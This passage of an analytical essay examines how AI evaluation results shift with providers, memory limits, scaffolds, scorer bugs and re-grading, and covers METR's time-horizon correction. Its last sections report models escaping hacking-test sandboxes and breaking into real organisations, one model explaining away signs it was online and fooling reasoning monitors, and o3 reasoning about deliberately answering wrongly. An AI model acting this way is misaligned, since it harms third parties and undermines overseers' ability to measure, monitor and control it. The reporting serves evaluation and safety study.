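How requests reach a provider can also affect scores. Fireworks was one of the two providers with scores around 80%, but it rejected some requests and cut off some replies when Epoch reached it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. OpenRouter paid for the runs on its platform, though the result was unfavorable to it. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point gap between its own interface and the standard one on the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench. Epoch also found that providers served the newer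 GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models, which is unfortunate because people most want results when a model has just come out.

### More memory, higher scores

The computer an agent works on can also change its score. Each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores did not match the public leaderboard, and that up to 6% of its runs failed because of errors in the test environment. Anthropic's system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly.

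Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six settings, from a strictly enforced limit to no limit. Environment errors fell from 5.8% of runs to 0.5% and the success rate rose by 6 points, but the two didn't change at the same pace.

Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut errors to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed (p = 0.40) because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 percentage points and raised the success rate by almost 4. Fewer crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of that gain, and the rest came from agents doing things the limit had prevented, such as installing large packages.

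Adding memory therefore fixed a fault at first, and adding more made the test easier. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a strict memory limit, they run out before writing any of the solution. Other models do the mathematics with Python's built-in tools and need much less memory. Anthropic considers both strict and generous limits legitimate, provided the tester reports which one applied. In a hacking test, a strict limit could lead testers to underestimate what an attacker with a bigger computer could do.

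The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its other models but has not rigorously tested other developers' models. It advises readers to doubt any leaderboard lead of less than 3 points unless the setups match.

### A safety experiment with 60,112 answers

These comparisons all concern ability. In 2026 a researcher ran a similar experiment on safety benchmarks, after preregistering the hypotheses and the main analysis. It covered six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2.

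The models answered four sets of questions. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A third set tests for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. The fourth, which combines XSTest and OR-Bench, checks whether a model refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones. A program marked the answers to the first three sets, which were multiple-choice, and Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers to the fourth.

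Each model answered in four ways:

- **Direct:** the model received the question and replied.
- **ReAct:** the model reasoned in steps and could use a few simple tools.
- **Critic:** a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first could revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model split the question into smaller ones, answered them in separate calls, and combined the results in a final call.

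The researcher discarded 2,000 answers because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, an example of the misrouting described in section 1. After this and other exclusions, 60,112 answers remained.

On average, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct and 75.0% for the critic. Both differences were within the 2-point margin that the researcher had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the rate to 68.6%, or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

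Some effects were larger than the averages. With the critic, accuracy on BBQ questions whose answer is in the passage fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, but rose slightly on questions where the right answer is "unknown". With map-reduce, the share of sycophancy questions on which the model resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 but rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. A tester who tried map-reduce on only one of these models would have been wrong about its effect on the other.

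Much of the loss under map-reduce seems to come from information the scaffold left out. In a sample of traced runs, only 8 of the 423 calls that answered the smaller questions contained any lettered options, although half of the original questions had them. The researcher then gave five models the options in every call on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. Four models recovered 40% to 91% of their losses, and Llama 4 recovered nothing.

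It is hard to say whether this was a fault. The scaffold worked as its designer intended, and a company that used it for multiple-choice questions would get the same bad answers. But few people ask a deployed assistant multiple-choice questions, so the 7.3-point drop is weak evidence that map-reduce makes a model less safe in ordinary use.

The researcher also asked five models 220 questions, each with and without answer options. Three of the question sets measure safety, and the other two are for comparison.

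| Questions | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% |

GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model when the models could see the answer options, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic when they could not. But a program scored one format and a judging model scored the other, so the gaps between the formats combine the effects of format and scorer. Having people check the judging model's decisions would help separate the two effects.

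The researcher built the test software mostly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Without that model's results, map-reduce still lowers safety by 5.6 points, but the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer statistically significant.

### The capital letter I

The clearest fault appeared in a side experiment with ready-made agent frameworks. CrewAI seemed to score 48 points higher than OpenAI's Agents SDK on the questions about AI facts, but the scoring code caused the gap. When the code could not find an answer in the usual form, it used the pattern `\b([A-Z])\b`, which matches any capital letter standing alone.

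The invented replies below all choose option B. The second column gives the first letter the pattern matches, and the third gives the first letter it would match if it accepted only A to E.

| Reply | Any capital letter | Only A to E |
|---|---|---|
| "B" | B | B |
| "I can determine that the answer is B." | I | B |
| "A transformer uses attention, so the answer is B." | A | A |

The original pattern marks the second reply wrong because it matches the pronoun "I" as the answer. Limiting the pattern to the letters A through E corrects this, but the third reply still fails. If the answer in the key were A, the third reply would earn a point for a wrong answer.

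Replies averaged one character through CrewAI and 765 through OpenAI's software, so the fault mostly affected the OpenAI replies. It caused errors of 32 to 41 points, enough to distort the ranking of the frameworks. Restricting the pattern to the letters A through E reduced the gap from 48 points to 15, and the researcher attributes the remaining 15 points to formatting too.

The main experiment avoided this fault because its code accepted only valid options and took the last marked answer in a reply. Llama 4 often writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the second rule raised its BBQ accuracy in one condition from 76.7% to 93.0%.

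In the side experiment, a second coding fault left the answer options out of the BBQ questions, so no model ever chose "unknown", and the frameworks appeared to make every model more biased. Both false results had plausible explanations, and the researcher found the faults only by reading the prompts and replies.

An earlier version of the main analysis also used keywords to detect refusals. With that scorer, 39.3% of the intermediate steps in one sample seemed to leak information, compared with 4.4% when a judging model was used.

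### If a group runs only one implementation

Deciding which of two differing scores is right requires finding a fault in one implementation or establishing what the benchmark was meant to measure. We also can't estimate from these experiments how common such faults are, because the researchers chose setups they had reason to think might differ, and people seldom write about two implementations that agree.

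A group with only one implementation of a test can't tell from its own results whether another implementation would give a different score. It can repeat the test many times and calculate a narrow margin of error, but the margin covers only the variation between runs. Epoch AI, for example, runs GPQA Diamond in Inspect, using a lightly modified version of the Inspect Evals code. It can compare its results with the scores that developers publish, and they match. A group that runs a private test of a dangerous ability on an unreleased model may have no such scores to compare with.

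Some checks cost much less than a second implementation. Testers can read a sample of replies beside their scores. The researcher found the capital-letter fault this way, after an analysis that varied the statistical choices had missed it. Testers can also run a second scorer on stored replies without paying for new ones. They can report unreadable answers separately, too. In the safety experiment, ReAct lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on the multiple-choice questions by 1.6 points when the researcher counted unreadable answers as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when the researcher excluded them.

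These checks find faults, but they don't show how much the result depends on which legitimate settings the tester chose. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more on a hacking test, and a new model scores 55% with one reasonable scaffold and 70% with another. A group that used only the first scaffold would report that the model was below the threshold and have no reason to doubt it.

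## Recalculating published scores from stored records

A group with only one implementation of a test can still check its scores if it kept the records. It can rescore the stored trajectories, recalculate the total costs, or redo the final statistics, all without running a model. Like the experiments in section 5, these checks can find faults that an audit of the questions would miss, such as a scorer that never ran on half the answers.

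Liu, whose work on HAL came up in section 3, used public records to recalculate parts of two leaderboards, HAL and the one for τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench. The audit, published in November 2026, took a few days and found four faults.

### A scorer that skipped half of an agent's work

HAL ran the same models on TAU-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, which is suited to this benchmark, and HAL's Generalist, which works on many. Liu looked at the 41 of 50 tasks whose solution reads or changes the airline's database. On these tasks, the Generalist scored 13 points lower across the nine models that ran with both scaffolds. A reader would likely conclude that a general-purpose scaffold lowers accuracy.

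In these tasks, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer, which is also a language model. The scorer compares the database at the end with the one that the correct actions would produce. However, it runs only if the conversation formally ends. Either the agent must call a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human, or the simulated customer must reply with a stop marker. An invented request to add a bag to a booking shows how this went wrong:

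1. The Generalist finds the booking, adds the bag and finishes its own loop.
2. It sends the customer one closing message and exits.
3. The simulated customer did not expect the message and usually replies without the stop marker.
4. The Generalist has already gone, so nothing more happens and the conversation never formally ends.
5. The scorer never runs. HAL stores a reward of zero, which looks the same as a failure.

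The scorer ran when the Generalist transferred the customer to a human, so the fault mainly affected conversations in which the agent tried to handle the request itself. The scorer ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's.

Liu replayed the agents' stored actions in a copy of the airline environment and applied the benchmark's own scoring rule to every conversation. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the 13-point gap disappeared. The table shows six of the nine models.

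| Model | Tool-Calling, re-graded | Generalist, as published | Generalist, every conversation graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

Every model's Generalist score went up, but the order of the two scaffolds reversed only for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each Generalist score is based on 40 to 82 conversations, so a gap of a few points could easily be due to chance.

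Most of the gain came from tasks where the correct solution only looks up information. An agent that changes nothing passes these tasks, even if it did nothing useful. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's score rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. That smaller gain is better evidence of real ability, because all 23 newly passed conversations contain the required change. The re-grade treats the two scaffolds alike, which the leaderboard did not, but the tie is weak evidence that the Generalist is as good as Tool-Calling at changing bookings.

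### Double costs and borrowed actions

The HAL leaderboard has a column showing what each result cost. The software that logs model calls records some of them twice, once for a wrapper function and once for the request the wrapper sends to the provider. Both entries contain the same response and usage figures, and HAL added the usage figures from both. Reported usage was exactly double the true figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46.

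HAL doubled the costs of some runs but not others, depending on the scaffold and the provider, which distorted cost comparisons between agents. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, all ten runs of one scaffold had correct costs, while most runs of the other two scaffolds cost about half of what HAL reported. HAL listed one airline run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, but it cost $74.99, and either price is plausible for fifty tasks. If the $40,000 total for HAL's first large study came from the same cost column, the study cost less than Kapoor and colleagues reported.

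Kapoor and colleagues on HAL's team had already removed the duplicates when they prepared transcripts for their own log analysis, but the code that calculated costs still counted them.

The third fault was in the trajectories. TAU-bench's environment keeps a list of every action taken in it. The scorer runs the reference solution in the same environment to find the correct final state, so the list also includes the scorer's actions. HAL stored the whole list as the agent's own. Liu found the scorer's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record contained the complete correct solution.

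This fault did not change the scores, but it could mislead anyone who studies the trajectories or trains a model on them. It also caused an error in the first version of Liu's audit, which searched for the scorer's actions only at the end of each record, where they usually appear. The audit missed 73 Generalist conversations in which HAL had added the agent's closing message after the scorer's actions. Liu posted a correction on 2 November.

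### New scoring code, old trajectories

τ²-bench includes a command for re-grading stored trajectories after the scorer changes. Liu re-graded public trajectories with four versions of the software and found that scores could change for good reasons, for debatable reasons, or by accident.

The developers fixed the scorer for the banking tasks, announced the change and warned that old and new scores were not comparable. No passing run became a failure, but the fix reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise comparisons among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

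The developers changed the pass criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. They listed the changes but did not warn that scores would no longer be comparable. Under the new criteria, 77 of 800 stored runs changed result, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Models' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

Re-grading went wrong on the telecom tasks. Both the agent and the simulated customer normally have tools, but in "solo" mode there is only an agent, which needs the customer's tools too. The re-grading command recognises solo mode by one specific agent name. Four stored files used a slightly different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every call to those tools failed. The command printed a warning for each failed call but still produced a score.

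Those four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which is good evidence that the name check caused the drop. Anyone who saw only the recalculated scores might have concluded that the original results were badly inflated.

### Notes beside unchanged numbers

Liu reported the three HAL faults on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three in its own archive. HAL's cost notes now state that some figures count the same response twice. The airline page describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's. A notice with the trajectories instructs users to remove the scorer's actions.

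The team responded in five weeks, which is quick given that it had stopped active work on the repository in July. But as of 3 November it had not recalculated the costs, and the archived scores and trajectories were unchanged. Anyone who downloaded the files in August, or copied a score into a paper, would not see the notes. By 3 November, the maintainers of TAU-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom fault was still waiting for approval.

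The audit is a preprint by one person and covers two leaderboards, so it does not show how common such faults are. The HAL findings are fairly secure, because Liu recalculated them with a second program and the maintainers reproduced them. The τ²-bench findings have had less outside checking, but Liu's re-grade of one banking result exactly matched the official score of 24.74%, which suggests the method was sound.

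Liu expects similar faults elsewhere because many agent tests have the same design. Their scorers wait for a conversation to end, their logs have several layers, and new versions of the software must read old files. This reasoning is plausible, but nobody has yet counted the faults on a representative set of leaderboards.

### What the trajectories contain besides the score

The airline tasks also had faults that re-grading with the original rules would not reveal. Kirgis and colleagues read trajectories from 13 models on the same benchmark, starting with tasks that almost no model passed and tasks that better models failed more often than weaker ones. AI judges then read the instructions, the trajectory and the reference solution, without seeing the recorded result, and decided whether the agent should have passed. The researchers then checked every task by hand.

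They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the reference solution conflicted with the airline's policy. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database or the scoring. They used pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent passes on all five attempts. Without the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The score doubled because the agents had passed almost none of the 25 removed tasks. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks is 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on the remaining 25 is 10. Removing those tasks would have doubled the score whether or not they were faulty, so the result depends on the hand checks. One reason to trust the checks is that another group had already reported many of the same faults, and Kirgis and colleagues learned of that report only after finishing their analysis.

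Trajectories can also show behaviour that the score leaves out. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but the simulated customer was about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy. In other tests that Kirgis and colleagues collected, agents found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs. In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly because it would be penalised for doing too well. A test of dangerous abilities that recorded only passes and failures would count deliberate wrong answers as inability.

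Reading trajectories at this scale requires AI judges, which also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues accept this but argue that checking a transcript for one particular behaviour is much easier than doing the task. That seems reasonable, although a judge may still report behaviour that isn't in the transcript, as a medical benchmark's developer found.

### HealthCraft and the limits of re-scoring

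HealthCraft tests whether AI agents can work safely in a simulated emergency department. An agent looks up patients, orders treatment and arranges transfers, and its work must meet a list of criteria, some of which are critical to safety. Dent (2026) reports in *HealthCraft* that results from the seventh trial version later proved unreliable because of six faults in the harness. For example, the scorer ignored qualifying words in some criteria. When Dent re-scored the stored trajectories with the corrected scorer, 611 verdicts changed, 602 of them from satisfied to unsatisfied.

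Re-scoring could not correct the other faults, because they had changed what the models did. In some cases, the tool description given to the model did not match the one the server used, so reasonable requests failed. Dent observes that GPT-5.4 follows these descriptions literally, while Claude Opus 4.6 adapts after an error message, so faulty tools hindered GPT-5.4 more. Finding out what GPT-5.4 would have done with working tools required new runs.

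| Measure | Model | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs passed | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| Runs passed | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 12.6% |
| Average reward | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.730 | 0.634 |
| Average reward | GPT-5.4 | 0.264 | 0.546 |

Claude leads on both measures in both versions, although Dent describes the change as a "qualitative re-ordering" of the models. Claude's lead fell from 22 points to 12 in runs passed and from 0.47 to 0.09 in average reward. Dent did not test the six repairs separately, so we can't tell how much each fault contributed.

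Dent also used the stored records to check the AI judge. HealthCraft logs every tool call, so a simple rule-based program can decide whether an agent ordered a particular treatment. Dent wrote rules for 44 criteria that the judge had previously assessed and compared the two methods on 264 verdicts. The verdicts differed in 63 cases. In 46 of these, the judge had given credit for a tool call that was not in the log.

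The rules also made mistakes. An early version counted badly formed orders as attempts to treat the patient, which Dent found only by reading individual cases. But a rule that searches a log makes the same mistake every time, so the mistake is easier to find and correct than details a judge occasionally invents.

### A borrowed component in MassSpecGym

The faults in HealthCraft affected one test, but in chemistry a fault spread from one project to the next as researchers reused each other's software. MassSpecGym is a benchmark for models that identify molecules from mass spectra, which are measurements of the fragments a molecule breaks into. In its first year, 26 papers reported results on it. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2026) found problems with the evaluation in at least 18 of them.

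Several teams had built their methods around MIST, a program that converts a spectrum into a description of the molecule. MIST's developers had tested it on one spectrum at a time, but other teams ran it on many at once. To process spectra of different lengths together, the software fills the shorter ones with dummy entries. The model should ignore these entries, but a line of code in two public versions of MIST gave them extra weight. Many teams also used the same trained copy of MIST, which performed far better than its documented training could explain.

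The auditors attached a program that proposes molecules to MIST and measured how often its first answer was right.

| Version of MIST | Spectra processed at once | First answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Widely reused copy | 24 | 31.75% |
| Widely reused copy | 1 | 10.73% |
| Newly trained, corrected copy | not stated | 3.29% |

The first two rows come from the same trained model and differ only in a setting that should have no effect. The auditors could not reproduce the inflated results by following the published training instructions. They suspect that information about the test molecules leaked into the reused copy, but they have not shown how.

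They also write that the corrections do not substantially change the ranking of methods. Most of the other methods did stay in a similar order, but there is some reason to disagree, because in their own table FRIGID overtook the combination with MIST. Before the corrections, the combination with MIST scored 31.75% and FRIGID, its nearest rival, scored 18.29%. Afterwards, FRIGID scored 9.05% and the combination with MIST scored 3.29%. FRIGID's score fell because an earlier version had used information about the test molecules to choose its training data.

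Scoring choices had spread in the same way. A molecule's standard identifier has 27 characters, and the first 14 describe which atoms connect to which. Chemists often cannot determine the rest from a mass spectrum, including whether a molecule is left- or right-handed. FRIGID scores 9.05% when its answers must match the first 14 characters and 4.97% when they must match all 27. A team that copies scoring code from another project may adopt either rule without realising there was a choice.

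### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work unsupervised for two hours. The time horizon is one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, so a mistake in it affects people who have never seen METR's software.

METR begins by estimating how long skilled people need for each of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model attempts each task several times. Reviewers check runs in which it may have cheated, and re-score some of them. According to a March 2026 note by METR (2026), the analysis then fits a curve to the results. In a simplified form, the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

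p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. These figures are close to the actual results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives as 12 hours and 70 minutes, based on METR's data file in October 2026.

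Until 3 March 2026, METR's code also subtracted a penalty for large values of β. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularization, to stop a statistical model from fitting noise, but METR had not intended to include one. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. A strong AI model passes most of the tasks, so the data determine the upper part of its curve much better than the point where it falls to 50%. A flatter curve reaches that point later and gives a longer horizon.

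Suppose the data fix the 80% point at 70 minutes. With a slope β of 0.60, the 50% horizon is 11.8 hours, but with a slope of 0.55 it is 14.5 hours. A small change in slope has a large effect because there are few very long tasks to constrain the curve.

When METR removed the penalty, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. Most 80% horizons rose, because the mistake had generally made them too short. METR did not need to rerun any models because it had kept the results of every attempt.

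Even a 20% error is small compared with the other uncertainty in these numbers. When Lee (2026) checked in April for *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Leaving out the public tasks lowers the model's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Counting its failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes also lowers the horizon, to 9 hours, even though that is a better performance, because the curve becomes steeper and reaches 50% sooner.

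Human times are another weak point. When METR announced the current task set in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Overestimating the times for the longest tasks would lengthen the strongest models' horizons. In its March note, METR calculated that correcting for this kind of noise might reduce Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, but warned readers not to rely on the exact figures.

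HCAST supplies 157 of the 228 tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues cite a bug in its scoring that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. The penalty had the opposite effect, making recent models look stronger.

METR publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can try other methods. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters more for forecasts than the penalty does, because forecasters often assume that each doubling is an equal step.

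### Who builds on the time horizon

Forecasters have relied heavily on METR's series. According to Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, called the series the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin thinks this trust is misplaced because the tasks are too artificial. Naam makes a similar criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and says that several well-known forecasts use the same idea and data. If so, their agreement is not independent confirmation, for the reasons in section 3.

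UK AISI and Anthropic also used the series to estimate the pace of progress. They published their estimates in May and June 2026, after METR's correction, so the corrected values were available to them. Lee's article gives the corrected figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

*METR Time Horizons*, an older forecast based on METR's January figures, put recent growth at about tenfold a year and suggested a median of three years until artificial general intelligence. If the correction lowered the value at the end of a year by 20% and left the value at the start unchanged, growth would fall from tenfold to eightfold, and the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 4. A trend over several years would change less. The correction would be worth making, but it would hardly change the forecast.

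People who had copied the old values had to notice the change for themselves. The update log on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mentions a "regularization mistake" in a single line dated 3 March, but doesn't give its size. METR published the full explanation less than three weeks later. In January, one of the original study's main authors had already warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements, as METR (2026) records in a note on their limitations.

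The current tasks have since become too easy for the strongest models, and METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful.

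Longer tasks should help correct the lower part of the curve, where the penalty distorted it most. But they may also change the results for models METR has already measured. The November values may not be comparable with those on an older chart unless METR calculated both with the same tasks and method.

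## Incidents at four AI companies that used the same test supplier

The faults described in section 6 gave people wrong numbers. In 2026, a fault in a supplier's test environments also harmed organisations not involved in the tests. The supplier was Irregular, a security firm with offices in Israel and the United States that runs hacking tests on AI developers' models before release. During these tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the internet and broke into real organisations' computer systems.

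The open connection may also have changed some scores, since a model with internet access can use more information and tools than one without. The companies' disclosures focus on the break-ins.

### When each company found out

Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and from a notice by OpenAI. The dates for Meta and Google come from press reports by The Next Web (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

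| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Anthropic's earliest known incident |
| April or later | Anthropic's other three incidents |
| May | Google's incidents, at three companies |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its records and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first report |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its notice |
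| 6 August | Meta discloses an incident |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports the January incident, which it found in August |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents |

The environments had an open internet connection, but Anthropic and OpenAI believed they were sealed, and the models were told they had no internet access. Anthropic writes that neither it nor Irregular knew about the connection until the July search. Google's environment was also supposed to be closed, according to *גוגל*, a report on the Israeli news site Ynet. Meta blamed a misconfiguration, which implies that it had also expected isolation.

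Constantin reports that Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July. That fits OpenAI's account, but Anthropic found its incidents itself and told Irregular. Irregular's late-July notices are the only public evidence of when Meta and Google found out.

Google did not publish a report. According to Ynet, Google explained that the incidents had caused no harm and that it had informed the three companies. The public learned of the incidents from *The Wall Street Journal*, seven weeks after Anthropic's first report.

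### One open connection, several scenarios

These accounts involve two separate faults. One is the open connection, and the other is that the fictional company a model had to attack happened to share its name with a real one.

| Incident | Open internet connection | Fictional name matched a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | yes | yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | yes | not reported |
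| Anthropic, internal research model | yes | not reported |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | yes | not reported |
| OpenAI | yes | yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | yes, according to press reports | not reported |
| Google, Gemini | yes, according to press reports | yes, according to press reports |

The companies' own pages show that all of Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's involved the open connection. The Opus 4.7 incident and OpenAI's also involved a matching name. Irregular describes only one such name and writes that a few customers' models encountered it, so models from both companies probably attacked the same organisation.

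In its 14 August account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces all the public disclosures to "a single evaluation scenario" and does not regard them as materially separate incidents. But Anthropic had already reported that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The two accounts contradict each other unless the companies mean different things by "scenario". The open connection is a more likely common cause.

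The cause of Google's incidents is less certain. Irregular told reporters that the breaches at all four companies were part of the same issue. In TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model mistook real websites for part of the test and that the supplier had since changed its testing processes, but she did not name a cause in that statement. The same article describes Gemini as bypassing safeguards, which would be a different failure. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the incidents to the partner's misconfiguration.

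Irregular's August account mentions one matching name and one other site with a similar name, which can't account for all three companies in Google's case. Google's tests therefore probably had the same open connection, but the claim that they shared a more specific cause depends on trusting Irregular.

The fault also affected some models more than others, as the bold-type fault in section 1 did. Irregular argues that the matching-name incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was easy to break into. Anthropic at first took a similar view, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks that Opus 4.7 acted recklessly in the matching-name incident and that Mythos 5 explained away considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic recreated the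 Mythos 5 case in a simulation, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

### Seven runs among 481 million transcripts

Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts. Within a day it had found three incidents in six runs. But the search missed a set of transcripts from other runs that had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while assembling records for METR, and they contained the January incident.

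It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of a search method. A scan with a 30% chance of missing any given incident would still find all four 24% of the time. AI reviewers can also miss incidents by believing what a model says about its situation. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept stating that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors accepted this.

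Someone reading a sample of transcripts by hand would probably have missed the incidents. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a person who read 1,000 random transcripts would have about a 10% chance of seeing an incident, and would have to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Each transcript could also take a long time to read, since the affected Anthropic runs each contained 10 to 34 hours of work.

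Irregular also points out that attacks are hard to pick out in the logs of a hacking test because the logs are full of them. This is a good explanation of why the transcripts were difficult to search, but a weaker excuse for missing the open connection, since any outside traffic in a sealed environment is a warning sign, whatever the model is doing. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have checked the connections beforehand and reviewed the network logs more thoroughly. UK AISI had a separate incident in July, in hacking tests that deliberately allowed internet access. According to OpenAI, whose model was one of those involved, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

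What a search finds also depends on what people look for. In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions that it had found in test transcripts, including attempts to get into US government websites (Engadget, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*). Public evaluations whose tasks reach live websites contributed to the problem, and Anthropic has stopped running some of them and moved others offline.

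### Why one disclosure led to others

Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a different test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. That incident did not involve Irregular's open connection, but it gave other developers a reason to look and an idea of what to look for.

Before OpenAI's disclosure, the other companies had little reason to search their transcripts for break-ins. Victims are usually a good source of warnings, but the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything. Searching many thousands of transcripts is also expensive, which is hard to justify for a problem that nobody has seen. The disclosure gave everyone who ran similar tests a reason to search. METR, for example, had made an initial scan of its own evaluations by the end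 of August and had no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party.

OpenAI's report on one problem apparently helped to uncover another, which involved OpenAI's own models. Anthropic's search led it to Irregular, and two days later Irregular notified OpenAI of the incident.

In the second model in section 3, a shared fault lasts 1/(np) years, where n is the number of users and p is the rate at which each user finds it. Here p was close to zero for about six months, so having several large customers did not shorten the exposure. Then one customer searched, and a second customer heard the news within days. Sharing a supplier let the warning spread quickly, but only after models had broken into real systems.

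### Irregular's explanation and its critics

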